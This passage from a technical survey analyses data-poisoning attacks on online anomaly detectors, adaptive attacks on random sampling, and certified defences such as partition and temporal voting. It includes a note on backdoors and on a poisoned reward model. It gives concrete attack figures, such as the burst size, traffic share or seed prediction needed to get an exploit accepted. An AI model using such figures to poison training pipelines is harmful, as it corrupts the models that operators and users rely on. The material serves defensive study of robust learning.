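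In each test, the detector started with 250 clean requests and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and the attacker supplied every new arrival. The attack succeeded after overwriting between 2% and 35% of the initial set, or roughly 5 to 88 requests. It moved the centre about half as fast as the theoretical attack on average-out. The approximations in building the requests may account for the slower movement, so the result is weak evidence that nearest-out slowed the attack. Kloft and Laskov did not run this test on the other rules because trivial methods can attack them.

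### An attacker with a limited share of arrivals

Clean requests normally keep arriving during an attack. To model this, Kloft and Laskov make each arrival an attack point with probability ν and otherwise a clean point from a fixed distribution with mean c₀. They analyse average-out and assume at first that the detector accepts every clean point.

An attack point at the edge adds 1/n to D, as before. A clean point lies at c₀ on average, so it pulls the centre back by D/n. The expected displacement therefore changes as follows:

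E(D_{i+1}) = E(D_i) + [ν − (1 − ν)E(D_i)]/n.

The push and the pull balance when D equals ν/(1 − ν). Starting from zero, the expected displacement after i arrivals is

E(D_i) = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i] × ν/(1 − ν).

This rises towards the limit and never passes it, however long the attack lasts. The limit is 0.053 radii for an attacker with 5% of arrivals, 0.25 for one with 20%, and 1 for one with half. The size of the set does not affect it, only the time needed to approach it. With n = 1,000 and a share of 5%, the expected displacement reaches 95% of the limit after about 3,150 arrivals. An exploit further outside the region than the limit should stay out. (The journal version prints this last condition with the inequality reversed.)

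Kloft and Laskov prove the limit of ν/(1 − ν) only for average-out, but a short argument extends it to any rule that ignores content. An attack point can lie at most one radius ahead of the current centre, so while the centre's expected displacement is at most ν/(1 − ν), the expected position of the next arrival, averaged over attack and clean points, is at most ν[1 + ν/(1 − ν)], which equals ν/(1 − ν). A rule that ignores content cannot favour the arrivals that are further ahead, so the expected mean of the set also stays within the limit. Oldest-out, random-out and keeping everything therefore have the same limit and differ only in how fast the attacker approaches it.

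This argument does not cover nearest-out, which may well do worse. If attack points lie in a region that clean requests rarely reach, a clean arrival will usually evict another clean point. Attack points could then accumulate until they make up much more than a fraction ν of the set, and the centre could move beyond the limit.

The limit also applies to the average over many possible runs, while an attacker needs the centre to move far enough only once. Kloft and Laskov also bound the variance. For a long attack with ν = 5% and n = 1,000, their bound allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.024 radii, almost half the limit of 0.053. The real fluctuation is probably smaller when clean data varies in many directions, because little of that variation lies along the attack direction. Still, a patient attacker could get an exploit just beyond the limit accepted. Their simulation of this model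 followed the predicted curve closely, but it used a working set of 100,000, for which the bound on the standard deviation is only about 0.0024 radii.

### Stopping updates when false alarms rise

The assumption that the detector accepts every clean point favours the defender. As the accepted region moves towards A, some clean points on the opposite side fall outside it. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back, and the attack speeds up.

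The same rejections can warn the operator. Kloft and Laskov propose stopping updates and restoring an earlier, safe version of the detector whenever the false alarm rate (the fraction of clean points that the detector rejects) exceeds a chosen value α. With this safeguard, they prove that the expected displacement stays below

[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

With α = 0, this equals the earlier limit. With α = 0.5% and ν = 5%, it is 0.058 radii instead of 0.053, so dropping the favourable assumption raises the limit only slightly. The proof also requires clean data to be symmetric along the attack direction, so that restoring the safe version never moves the centre towards A.

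To choose α, they attacked a detector trained on 1,000 requests and measured its false alarm rate on 500 others. For each value of ν they tried, they took the highest rate in 10 runs of 10,000 attack steps. They concluded that a threshold of 0.5% would not disrupt normal operation, but the measurement is coarse because 0.5% of 500 requests is 2.5 requests.

In a deployed system, the operator does not know the actual false alarm rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new training data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate it. Drift is a more serious difficulty because it also raises the false alarm rate. When legitimate traffic changes, this safeguard could stop the detector from updating just when it needs to adapt. An attacker could also push the rate over the threshold to keep the detector out of date.

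### How much traffic an attacker needs

If an exploit lies D radii outside the accepted region, the attacker needs a share of at least D/(1 + D), which comes from solving D = ν/(1 − ν) for ν. Kloft and Laskov calculated this critical share for all 20 exploits, using detectors trained on 1,000 requests. The distances ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii, and the critical shares from 5.5% to 15.2%. Fifteen of the exploits needed between 13% and 15.2%, and the other five needed less than 10%.

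The journal version and the technical report summarise this range as 5% to 20%, but no value in their tables exceeds 15.2%. The shorter conference paper, *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), gives 5% to 15%, which fits the data.

They checked the prediction by simulating attacks on average-out. For the most distant exploit, aimed at a file-sharing feature of Microsoft's web server, the predicted critical share was 15.2%. The attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of arrivals and succeeded at 16%. For the closest exploit, the predicted critical share was 5.5%, and the attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. (The journal text gives the share for the failed attack as 0.45, but the graph shows 0.045.) The theory is accurate for these two exploits when the simulated attack follows the theory's assumptions.

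Kloft and Laskov argue that generating this much traffic would be extremely expensive on a highly visible site. But it would have been easy on the server they recorded, which received about 14,500 requests a day. An attacker could reach a 15.2% share of the traffic there by sending about 2,600 requests a day, or fewer than two a minute. With a share of 20% and a working set of 1,000, the expected displacement would reach 0.179 radii after about 1,570 arrivals, about 315 of them from the attacker. This would take about two hours at the recorded rate of clean traffic.

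### Bursts, drift and labels

The limit on displacement depends on the attacker's share staying constant. By the full-control formula, 179 attack requests in a row are enough to make the detector accept the most distant exploit when n = 1,000 and the rule is average-out. If the attacker sent them in one burst and nothing else that day, they would make up about 1.2% of the recorded server's daily requests, far below the critical share of 15.2%. Later clean requests would pull the centre back, but the exploit could already have been accepted. To rely on the limit, an operator therefore has to control the attacker's share over periods much shorter than the time it takes to replace the working set.

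Periodic retraining makes distant targets harder to reach because the accepted region stays fixed between training runs, so the attacker cannot place each point further out than the last. One run can move the centre by at most one radius, even if attack points fill the whole set, so moving it three radii takes at least three runs. Periodic retraining gives much less protection against an exploit 0.179 radii away, since 179 points at the edge are enough if all of them are in the set of 1,000 at a single run.

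The proof also assumes that the mean of the clean data stays at c₀. If drift moves the clean mean by δ radii towards the exploit, and the detector continues to accept clean points, the limit measured from the original centre becomes δ + ν/(1 − ν). An attacker who controls 5% of arrivals could get the most distant exploit accepted once drift had moved the clean mean about 0.13 radii towards it. Drift in the opposite direction would make the attack harder. An attacker who can choose among many exploits could wait until drift moves the clean mean far enough towards one of them.

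Other assumptions make the attacker more powerful than a real one. The results also hold for detectors that use kernels, which are functions that measure similarity in a transformed space and allow accepted regions with more complicated shapes. For these detectors, the proofs assume the attacker can place a point anywhere in the transformed space, but a real attacker can reach only the points that correspond to actual requests.

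The detector has a single class and no labels, so the results do not directly cover an attacker who mislabels examples. Kloft and Laskov call for extending the analysis to more complex learning algorithms. One simple extension is a classifier that stores a mean for each class and assigns each new item to the class with the nearest mean. If it admits a labelled example only when the example lies within r of the mean for that label, the same proof limits how far the attacker can move each class's mean. Here ν is the attacker's share of arrivals with that label. In a rare class where half the arrivals are injected, the limit is r, even if the attacker supplies only a tiny part of the whole stream. The attacker can also move the means of two classes at once, which shifts the boundary between them further than moving one would.

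Without the distance test, there is no limit on how far one example can move the mean, even in this simple case. In a class with 1,000 stored examples, one mislabelled example placed 1,000 radii from the mean would move the mean by one radius. The proofs therefore depend on the admission filter as much as on the retention rule. They do not apply to a spam filter that counts words or to a neural network, because neither classifies examples by their distance from a mean.

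## Proofs about random sampling against an adaptive attacker

Kloft and Laskov's proofs concern one simple detector. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev study only the sampling, without a model. They prove that a large enough random sample still represents the stream when an attacker watches the sample and chooses each new example based on it. The required size depends on how many properties of the stream the sample has to reproduce.

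### The game between sampler and attacker

The game lasts n rounds. In each round, the attacker submits an example, the sampler decides at random whether to keep it and what to evict, and the attacker then sees the whole updated sample. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows everything about the sampling method except the sampler's future random choices.

Before the game starts, the rules fix a collection R of subsets of the set of possible examples. One subset might be the messages that contain a certain phrase. The sampler wins if the final sample is an ε-approximation of the stream for the subsets in R. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev call a sampler (ε, δ)-robust if it wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker strategy.

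This attacker supplies every arrival. A guarantee against it also covers attackers who supply only some of the arrivals, because this attacker could submit randomly drawn clean messages in most rounds. The guarantee also covers streams that react to the model when no attacker is involved. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of navigation apps, which measure traffic to direct drivers and so change the traffic they measure.

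### The bisection attack

The attack is easiest to follow against Bernoulli sampling, which keeps each arriving example with a fixed probability and never removes one it has kept. Suppose the examples are numbers between 0 and 1. The attacker starts with the whole range and always submits the midpoint of the current range. If the sampler keeps the number, the attacker moves to the upper half of the range, and otherwise to the lower half. The table shows six rounds in which the sampler happens to keep the second and fifth numbers.

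| Round | Range | Number submitted | Kept? | Next range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | No | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | No | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.3125 | No | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 5 | 0.25 to 0.3125 | 0.28125 | Yes | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |
| 6 | 0.28125 to 0.3125 | 0.296875 | No | 0.28125 to 0.296875 |

The sample now holds 0.25 and 0.28125, the two smallest of the six numbers. Whatever random choices the sampler makes, each new number lies above everything it has kept and below everything it has rejected, so the sample always consists of exactly the smallest numbers in the stream. An operator who used this sample to estimate the stream's median would be badly wrong.

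A reservoir does slightly better because it later evicts some of the numbers that enter it. Every number that ever entered is still smaller than every number that never did. With a reservoir of 1,000 and a stream of one million, about 7,900 numbers enter at some point, so the whole reservoir comes from roughly the smallest 0.8% of the stream.

The attack needs extremely fine precision because each round halves the range. A stream of n numbers therefore takes about n binary digits per number. With 64-bit whole numbers, the attacker runs out of new values after 64 rounds, before a reservoir of 1,000 is full. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev describe this version as theoretical only, since storing a single example would take memory proportional to the length of the stream.

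They also give a version of the attack that needs fewer bits per number because it cuts the range unevenly. The sampler rejects most numbers, so the attacker submits one near the top of the range. A rejection then removes only a thin slice of the range, while the rare acceptance removes almost all of it. By a rough calculation, each number in the example with a reservoir of 1,000 and a million arrivals takes about 67,000 bits instead of a million.

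That is about 8 kilobytes, which fits in a long email. Alphabetical order lets us treat messages as numbers of this kind, so an attacker who could watch the reservoir could in principle fill it with the messages that come first alphabetically in the stream. This would mislead a model only if its decisions depended on alphabetical order down to the thousandth character, and a spam filter's do not. The danger therefore depends on how much detail an example can hold and on which subsets matter to the model.

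### A sample size that is always enough

The main theorem states that a reservoir is (ε, δ)-robust, whatever the attacker does, if

k ≥ 2(ln|R| + ln(2/δ))/ε²,

where |R| is the number of subsets in the collection. To represent one million subsets to within 5 percentage points (ε = 0.05) with 99% probability (δ = 0.01), a reservoir of about 15,300 examples is enough. The length of the stream does not appear in the formula.

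The required sample size depends much less on the number of subsets than on the accuracy. Raising the number of subsets from a million to a trillion increases the required size only to about 26,300, but reducing ε to 1 percentage point increases it to about 382,000. With a working set of 1,000 and a million subsets, the guarantee is that the set's frequencies lie within about 20 points of the stream's, with the same 99% probability. Even for a single subset, the margin is about 10 points. Actual samples may be much more accurate, because the formula covers the worst possible attacker.

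The usual proof that a random sample is representative assumes that the stream is fixed in advance, so it fails against an adaptive attacker. Suppose 50,000 messages in a fixed stream of a million contain a certain phrase. The sampler picks positions without regard to content, so the number of those messages it picks follows a known distribution, and standard inequalities show that it is rarely far from 5% of the sample. An adaptive attacker who sees that few messages with the phrase have entered the sample may send more or stop. The number of such messages in the stream then depends on the same random choices as the number in the sample.

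Ben-Eliezer and Yogev instead follow the sample one arrival at a time. If s of the k examples in the reservoir belong to a given subset after i − 1 arrivals, then the estimated number of examples from that subset in the stream so far is (i − 1)s/k. The proof tracks the gap between this estimate and the true number.

Suppose the attacker next sends an example outside the subset. It enters the sample with probability k/i and, if it enters, evicts one of the subset's examples with probability s/k, so s falls by one with probability s/i. The expected new value of s is s(i − 1)/i. Multiplying by the new scaling factor, i/k, gives an expected estimate of (i − 1)s/k, so neither the expected estimate nor the true number has changed. If the attacker instead sends an example from the subset, a similar calculation shows that both rise by exactly 1. The expected gap between them stays the same in both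 cases.

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. A gambler's winnings in a fair game are an example. The attacker is like a gambler who can use everything that has happened so far to choose the next bet but cannot improve the odds, so the sample can become unrepresentative only by chance.

The rest of the proof bounds how large the gap can grow by luck. The i-th arrival can change the gap by as much as i/k, but such large changes are rare. Azuma's inequality, the best-known one for martingales, depends only on the largest possible change, so it would give a much weaker result. The proof uses an inequality that also depends on the variance. This gives a probability of at most 2e^(−ε²k/2) that one subset's frequencies in the sample and the stream differ by ε or more. Multiplying this by |R| covers all the subsets, and setting the product equal to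 δ gives the formula for k.

### Repeated training

This theorem guarantees a representative sample only at the end of the stream, but an operator who retrains every night needs one each time. The simplest solution is to divide the allowed failure probability among the training runs. For 365 runs in the example above, the required sample size rises from about 15,300 to about 20,000. Keeping the sample representative after every arrival in a stream of a million requires about 26,300 examples.

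For very long streams, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev reduce the extra sample size further. They check the sample only each time the stream has grown by a factor of about 1 + ε/4, because few sample members change between checks. Guaranteeing a representative sample at every moment then adds only terms of order ln(1/ε) and ln ln n to the numerator of the formula, and ln ln n is only about 3.3 for a trillion arrivals. Bernoulli sampling cannot offer this guarantee, because it will probably miss the first arrival and leave the sample empty after the stream has begun.

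### From VC dimension to Littlestone dimension

For a stream fixed in advance, the required sample size depends on the VC dimension of R rather than the number of subsets. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of examples that the subsets can split in every possible way. Suppose the examples are numbers and each subset contains every number up to some value b. These subsets can include or exclude any single number, but none contains the larger of two numbers without the smaller, so the VC dimension is 1. A modest sample is therefore enough for a fixed stream, even with infinitely many values of b.

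Ben-Eliezer and Yogev use the bisection attack, which exploits these subsets, to prove that a reservoir smaller than a constant times ln|R|/ln n can fail even though the VC dimension is 1. An adaptive attacker therefore makes a larger sample necessary, but this lower bound is well below the size that their positive theorem proves sufficient.

Alon and colleagues found that the Littlestone dimension is the right replacement for the VC dimension. The tree below illustrates this dimension using the numbers 1 to 7 and the eight subsets "everything up to b", with b from 0 to 7. It identifies a subset with three questions, each about whether the subset contains the number shown. "No" leads left and "yes" leads right.

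```
          4
        /   \
       2     6
      / \   / \
     1   3 5   7
```

The answers yes to 4, no to 6 and yes to 5 identify the subset with b = 5. Each of the other seven possible sequences of answers also matches a subset. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every sequence of answers matches a subset. It is 3 in this example, 19 for the whole numbers from 1 to a million, and infinite for the real numbers.

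The attacker can also use the tree to carry out the bisection attack. The attacker submits the number at the top, moves right if the sampler keeps it or left if not, and repeats this with each number it reaches. At the end, some subset in R contains every number the sampler has kept and none that it has rejected, so the subset's frequency in a Bernoulli sample is 100%.

The VC dimension uses one fixed group of examples, while the Littlestone dimension uses a tree, in which the next example can depend on the previous answers, as an adaptive attacker's choices do. Dogariu and Yu (2023) point out in *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning* that the Littlestone dimension is therefore never smaller than the VC dimension.

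A reservoir needs a size of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², where d is the Littlestone dimension. Alon and colleagues do not specify the constant, so this formula cannot give a replacement for the 15,300 in the earlier example. It can still be a large improvement, because d is at most log₂|R| and may be far smaller. If each subset consists of a single possible message, d is 1 however many messages there are. An operator who only wants to know how often each exact message occurs can therefore use a much smaller sample than the earlier formula requires.

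The proof introduces a second random sample, also of size k, that the attacker knows nothing about. If the first sample misrepresents the stream, it will usually misrepresent the second sample too, so it is enough to compare the two. This reduces a stream of any length to 2k examples. The problem becomes a game in which a painter colours each example red or blue at random, while the attacker watches the colours and tries to produce a subset with far more of one than the other. Alon and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the imbalance is at most of order √(k(d + ln(1/δ))).

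The same dimension determines which collections of classifiers are learnable online. In online learning, a learner predicts labels one at a time and sees the correct label after each prediction, while an opponent chooses both the examples and the labels. A collection is learnable online if the learner's average number of extra mistakes per round, compared with the best classifier in the collection, approaches zero as the game gets longer. Littlestone, and later Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, had shown that this is possible exactly when d is finite. Alon and colleagues prove that a sample of limited size can represent every stream under exactly the same condition. They also use their method to settle a question open since 2009, showing that the smallest achievable number of extra mistakes after T rounds is of order √(dT).

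According to Alon and colleagues, no sample of limited size can represent every stream when d is infinite, even if the sampler looks at each example's content and can delete stored examples. A sampler that never deletes examples also needs a sample size at least proportional to d.

### What the guarantee means for a classifier

These results apply to training if each example is a message together with its label, and R contains, for each possible classifier, the set of labelled messages it gets wrong. The frequency of this set in the stream is the classifier's error rate on the stream, and its frequency in the sample is the classifier's error rate on the training data. If the sample is an ε-approximation, every classifier's error rate on the sample is within ε of its error rate on the stream.

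The guarantee must cover every classifier because the attacker can influence which one training produces. If training selects the classifier with the lowest error on the sample, that classifier's error on the stream is at most 2ε above the lowest achievable.

The required sample size becomes impractical for large models. A linear spam filter with 1,000 32-bit weights has up to 2^32,000 possible settings. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 17.7 million examples. For a network with a million such weights, it gives about 17.7 billion. Smaller samples may well be enough in practice, but this theorem doesn't show that they are.

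More importantly, the sample represents the whole stream, including the injected examples. If a fraction ν of the stream is injected, combining the 2ε above with the worst case on the injected examples shows that the trained classifier's error rate on clean arrivals exceeds the best achievable by at most (ν + 2ε)/(1 − ν). The bound is about 3 percentage points if ν and ε are both 1%, and about 16 points if both are 5%.

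A limit on average error gives little protection against a backdoor. If 1% of the stream carries a trigger and a false label, a classifier with the backdoor has an error rate on the stream one percentage point lower than an otherwise identical classifier without it. A more representative sample preserves this difference more reliably, so training on it is more likely to produce a classifier with the backdoor.

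### Why random-out remains vulnerable

These proofs are consistent with Kloft and Laskov's finding that an attacker can steadily drag a detector's centre when the operator uses random-out. The proofs apply to a reservoir, which represents the whole stream, whereas random-out mainly represents recent arrivals.

Oldest-out, the simplest case, keeps exactly the last k arrivals. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev note that a deterministic method that works on fixed streams also works against an adaptive attacker, so the window remains an exact record of recent arrivals. But an attacker who sends all of the last k examples controls the whole training set.

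A similar argument applies to random-out. It compares the working set with a weighted version of the stream, in which each arrival has 1 − 1/k times the weight of the next. The expected gap between a subset's frequency in the working set and its frequency in the weighted stream is multiplied by 1 − 1/k at each arrival, whatever the attacker sends. Random evictions keep creating new gaps, but their combined standard deviation stays below about 0.35/√k, or 1.1 percentage points when k = 1,000. Random-out is therefore hard to bias by watching the sample, but it is still vulnerable because an attacker can supply most of the recent arrivals.

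Ben-Eliezer and Yogev compare the sample with everything that arrived, while Kloft and Laskov compare the detector's centre with its position before the attack. If an attacker supplies every arrival for long enough, a sample that represents the stream must consist mostly of the attacker's examples.

A short calculation shows how fast this happens when the detector's working set is a reservoir. The attacker places the i-th arrival at the edge of the accepted region, one radius r ahead of the centre. It enters with probability k/i. If it enters, it replaces a random member, which on average lies at the centre, so the centre moves by an average of r/k. The expected movement per arrival is

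(k/i) × (r/k) = r/i.

If N clean examples arrived before the attack, the centre's expected displacement after m attack points, measured in radii, is the sum of 1/i from i = N + 1 to N + m. This sum is at most ln(1 + m/N) and does not depend on the reservoir's size. No other strategy can produce a larger expected displacement, because no accepted point can lie more than one radius ahead of the centre.

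The furthest exploit that Kloft and Laskov measured was at a distance of 0.179 radii. With k = 1,000 and N = 10,000, moving the centre that far takes an average of about 1,960 attack points, compared with 179 under random-out. Moving it by one radius takes about 17,200, compared with 1,000. An attacker may succeed a little sooner by luck, because the random admissions alone give the displacement a standard deviation of about 0.013 radii by the time it reaches 0.179.

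This protection comes from the long clean history. If the attack begins when the reservoir has just filled, with N = 1,000, reaching the first target takes about 196 points. A long history also slows adaptation to legitimate changes by the same amount.

### Attackers who see or predict the sampler's state

The monograph *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) presents the proofs by Ben-Eliezer and Yogev and refers to Alon and colleagues for stronger bounds. It describes the sampling game as a white-box model because the attacker sees the sampler's internal state. In a black-box model, an attacker sees only the method's outputs.

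Some other methods fail even against a black-box attacker. Woodruff and Zhou analyse one example, the AMS sketch, which estimates the size of a long list of counts from a few random sums. It gives each item a random plus or minus sign at the start and keeps it throughout. An attacker can watch how the estimate changes, find items whose signs reinforce each other, and send only those. A reservoir makes a new random choice at every arrival, so an attacker learns nothing about the next choice from earlier ones.

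Its security therefore depends on random numbers that the attacker cannot predict. Woodruff and Zhou warn that the guarantee of a related sampling method may fail if an attacker can work out the random number generator's seed. Suppose a reservoir of 1,000 has already processed 10,000 clean arrivals. About 693 of the next 10,000 arrivals will enter. An attacker who could predict their positions and time messages to fill them would need only 6.9% of these arrivals to take over about half the reservoir. Without the prediction, the same number of messages would occupy about 3.5% of it.

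Woodruff and Zhou also cover importance sampling, which favours examples with high sensitivity. An example's sensitivity is the largest share of the total error that it could cause under any candidate solution. The merge-and-reduce method summarises each block of the stream by a small weighted sample chosen this way, then repeatedly merges pairs of summaries and samples again. An adaptive attacker cannot break this method either, because the algorithm summarises each block only after the block is complete and uses new random numbers each time. But a single injected example far from all the others has a very high sensitivity, so the method will almost certainly keep it, whereas a reservoir would probably reject it if it arrived late in the stream.

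## Guarantees against attacks limited in time or frequency

An operator can train many models on different parts of the data and let them vote, rather than rely on one representative sample. An attack that reaches only a few models then cannot overturn a clear majority. This lets the operator certify individual predictions, which means proving that a prediction would have been the same without the attack, provided the attack stayed within a stated limit.

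### Limiting the number of injected examples

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the basic method. A hash of each example's content assigns the example to one of k parts, where k is the number of models, not the size of the working set. The operator trains one model on each part and predicts the class with the most votes.

An injected example enters one part, so it can change at most one vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up cuts the winner's lead by two. If 1,000 models split 700 to 300, the attacker needs at least 200 injected examples to force a tie and 201 to reverse the result. The proof holds for injected examples with any content and any labels. The hash must depend only on the example itself, because otherwise one insertion could move other examples between parts. Training must also be deterministic, which Levine and Feizi ensure by sorting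 the examples and fixing the random seeds.

The drawback is that each model is trained on very little data. With 60,000 images of handwritten digits split into 3,000 parts, each model trained on about 20 images and was right only 49.54% of the time, but the vote was right 93.36% of the time. At least half of the test images had a certificate against 509 insertions or deletions, or about 0.85% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of 50,000 small colour photographs, the largest number certified for at least half of the test images was nine, with 50 parts and an accuracy of 70.16%. With 250 parts it fell to five, because the individual models became too inaccurate to agree.

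Certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the images and use its own part only for the labels. With this change, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 false labels, at an accuracy of 89.02%. Voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger cannot fool a model trained on clean data (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023).

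Researchers still build on this method. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by using each example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if its conjecture is true and the models learn from as little data as possible. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies the vote to generated text. It also calculates how many predictions a single attack could change, whereas Levine and Feizi let the attacker prepare a separate attack for each test image.

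### Limiting the attack in time

A limit on the number of poisoned examples works poorly for a stream, because an attacker can often send more easily. The burst of 200 examples in the earlier calculations would far exceed a certificate that covers nine. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, by Wang and Feizi, therefore uses the dates of the examples instead of their number. An attack's earliness is the time from its first poisoned example to the present, and its duration is the time from its first poisoned example to its last. The attacker can send any number of examples within that period.

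The guarantee depends on the attacker being unable to forge timestamps. The attacker can still choose when to send an example, or block a clean one and insert it later. The operator can date each example by when it was first seen. An email sender, for instance, can write any date in the message header but cannot change the receiving server's record of when the message arrived.

The defence, temporal aggregation, trains a new model at the end of each period, say a month, on the data from the last n periods. The latest k models then vote on each prediction. The operator drops the oldest data, as under oldest-out, but keeps the older models for the vote.

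The proof of the earliness certificate counts votes. Suppose the attack began e months ago, so every poisoned example dates from the last e months. Only the latest e models can have trained on any of them, whatever the value of n, because the operator trained the others before the attack began. Let V_c be the number of votes for class c among the k − e older models. In the worst case, the attacker controls all of the latest e votes and gives them to one rival class y. Class c still wins if

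V_c > V_y + e for every other class y,

or if the two sides are equal and the tie-break favours c. The older models are identical with and without the attack, so c wins in both cases. The operator can check this condition using the models in service, even if some of them are poisoned.

With k = 24 monthly models that all agree, V_c is 24 − e and V_y is 0. The prediction therefore survives any attack that began up to 12 months ago, or 11 if the tie-break favours the rival. If the six oldest models had voted for the rival, the certificate would cover only six months. If the six latest had voted for the rival instead, it would still cover 12, because the proof already counts the latest votes as lost.

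An attack that lasts d months can affect every model whose n-month window overlaps it, which is up to n + d − 1 models. The outcome of a unanimous vote of 24 does not change if at most 12 models are affected, so the certified duration is 13 − n months. The table shows how this duration falls as the window gets longer, with figures in brackets for when the tie-break favours the rival.

| Months of data per model (n) | Certified earliness, in months | Certified duration, in months |
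|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 (11) | 12 (11) |
| 3 | 12 (11) | 10 (9) |
| 6 | 12 (11) | 7 (6) |
| 12 | 12 (11) | 1 (0) |

If an attacker poisoned the data for two months and stopped 18 months ago, the attack is too early for the first certificate, but the second covers it for windows of up to 11 months.

The earliness proof holds however the affected models vote, so it covers an adaptive attacker. It also covers clean users who change their behaviour in response to a poisoned model, since their messages arrive after the attack began. The duration certificate does not cover such reactions if they continue after the attack stops.

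The vote resists legitimate change just as strongly. If a new kind of fraud appears and all the older models classify it as ordinary mail, the vote stays wrong for about a year, even if every new model recognises the fraud at once. An operator could get the same 12-month protection from a single model trained only on data at least 12 months old, and that protection would cover every prediction. The advantage of voting is that recent models can decide the cases on which the older ones disagree.

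### A test on news headlines

In 2023, Wang and Feizi tested temporal aggregation on 191,939 news headlines in 41 categories, collected over 71 months. The baseline classifier was right 54.09% of the time. Temporal aggregation certified a sizeable share of predictions for 8 to 11 months of earliness and for 6 to 9 months of duration. A prediction was certified when the models agreed strongly enough for the proof to apply.

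The effect of the window's length varied between categories. With longer windows, accuracy fell from 59.00% to 25.56% on World News but rose from 52.30% to 62.26% on Travel. Travel headlines probably change little from year to year, so more data helps, while old World News examples make the classifier less accurate. A short window also gives a longer certified duration, so it improves both accuracy and duration for an operator who mainly handles fast-changing material. For slow-changing material, the operator has to trade accuracy against duration.

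The method works with any classifier, so a better one might raise the certified share. But if all 24 models start from the same pretrained network, the certificates do not cover poison in that network's training data, because that poison could affect every vote.

### An adaptive attacker with no time limit

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) bounds the damage to a single model that updates after every example. Each example comes from the attacker with fixed probability ν. The attacker sees the model's whole history and can choose any example from a fixed set A, such as all those that would pass an outlier test. The attack can go on forever, and the proof does not use dates.

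An adaptive attacker may do little harm today in order to do more tomorrow. To account for this, the proof gives each state θ of the model a score λ(θ), which represents the future damage that the state makes possible. Let ℓ(θ) be the present damage, such as the average prediction loss, and θ′ the state after the next update. Suppose that for every state and every example in A,

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) ≤ C.

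The long-run average damage is then at most C. Bose and colleagues prove this with linear programming, but it also follows from adding up the inequality over T updates. The intermediate scores cancel, leaving only the first and last. If the scores are bounded, these two terms become negligible when divided by T as T grows. Any λ gives a valid bound, so the practical task is to find one that makes C small.

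For example, suppose a model estimates an average by moving a small step towards each new number, and the attacker's numbers must lie within r of the true average. With λ proportional to the squared error, the bound on the average squared error approaches (νr)² as the steps get smaller. An attacker who always sends the most extreme number allowed on one side reaches this value, so an attacker who supplies 5% of arrivals can shift the estimate by about 0.05r. Kloft and Laskov's limit is slightly higher, at 0.053 radii, because their accepted region moves with the detector's centre, while the set A stays fixed.

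Bose and colleagues also propose defending this kind of estimate by adding random noise to each update. They tuned the noise on ten bell-shaped distributions in 20 dimensions and tested it on 50 others, where the error was much lower than with no defence. However, noise cannot help against the best possible attacker. An attacker who sees the data and the model can work out how much the noise has contributed and choose the same examples as if there were none. Because the noise is independent of everything else, it then only adds to the squared error. The reported improvement probably depends on the attack they simulated.

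The results for linear classifiers are more useful. Bose and colleagues chose the learning rate and the regularisation strength (which limits the size of the model's weights) by balancing accuracy on clean data against the certified worst case. For a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, they chose these settings using other pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9. With ν between 1% and 5%, three kinds of attack each caused less loss than the certified worst case. This would be true of any valid bound, so it does not show how close the bound is to the damage that the best attacker could do.

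Bose and colleagues also tested a reward model on HelpSteer, a public set of answers that people had rated for qualities such as helpfulness. Poor settings left the model vulnerable, and the researchers used the certificates to find better ones. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, a summary from one researcher's employer, presents the framework as a way to protect reward models in reinforcement learning. The experiment supports this only for a linear reward model on top of a fixed language model. The researchers leave deep networks to future work.

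The certificate limits average loss, so it does not guarantee any single prediction. Loss could also be ten times the certified level for up to a tenth of the time and still satisfy the guarantee.

### Limiting the number of poisoned batches

In continual learning, a model learns from a series of batches, called tasks, usually without access to most of the earlier data. Poisoning a single task can cause lasting damage. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who could change only the current task and knew nothing about the model. Ordinary image corruptions still reduced both the model's accuracy on past tasks and its ability to learn new ones.

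In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) investigate how many tasks an attacker can poison before no guarantee is possible. They study methods that fit each new task while penalising distance from the previous model. They leave to future work methods that replay stored examples, which have their own weaknesses.

Their negative result has a simple proof for a model that estimates a single number. Task t supplies a noisy measurement y_t, and the operator updates the estimate to

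w_t = c_t w_{t−1} + (1 − c_t) y_t,

where c_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old estimate to keep. Suppose the attacker adds a constant Δ to every measurement. If m_t is the expected error after task t, then

m_t − Δ = c_t (m_{t−1} − Δ).

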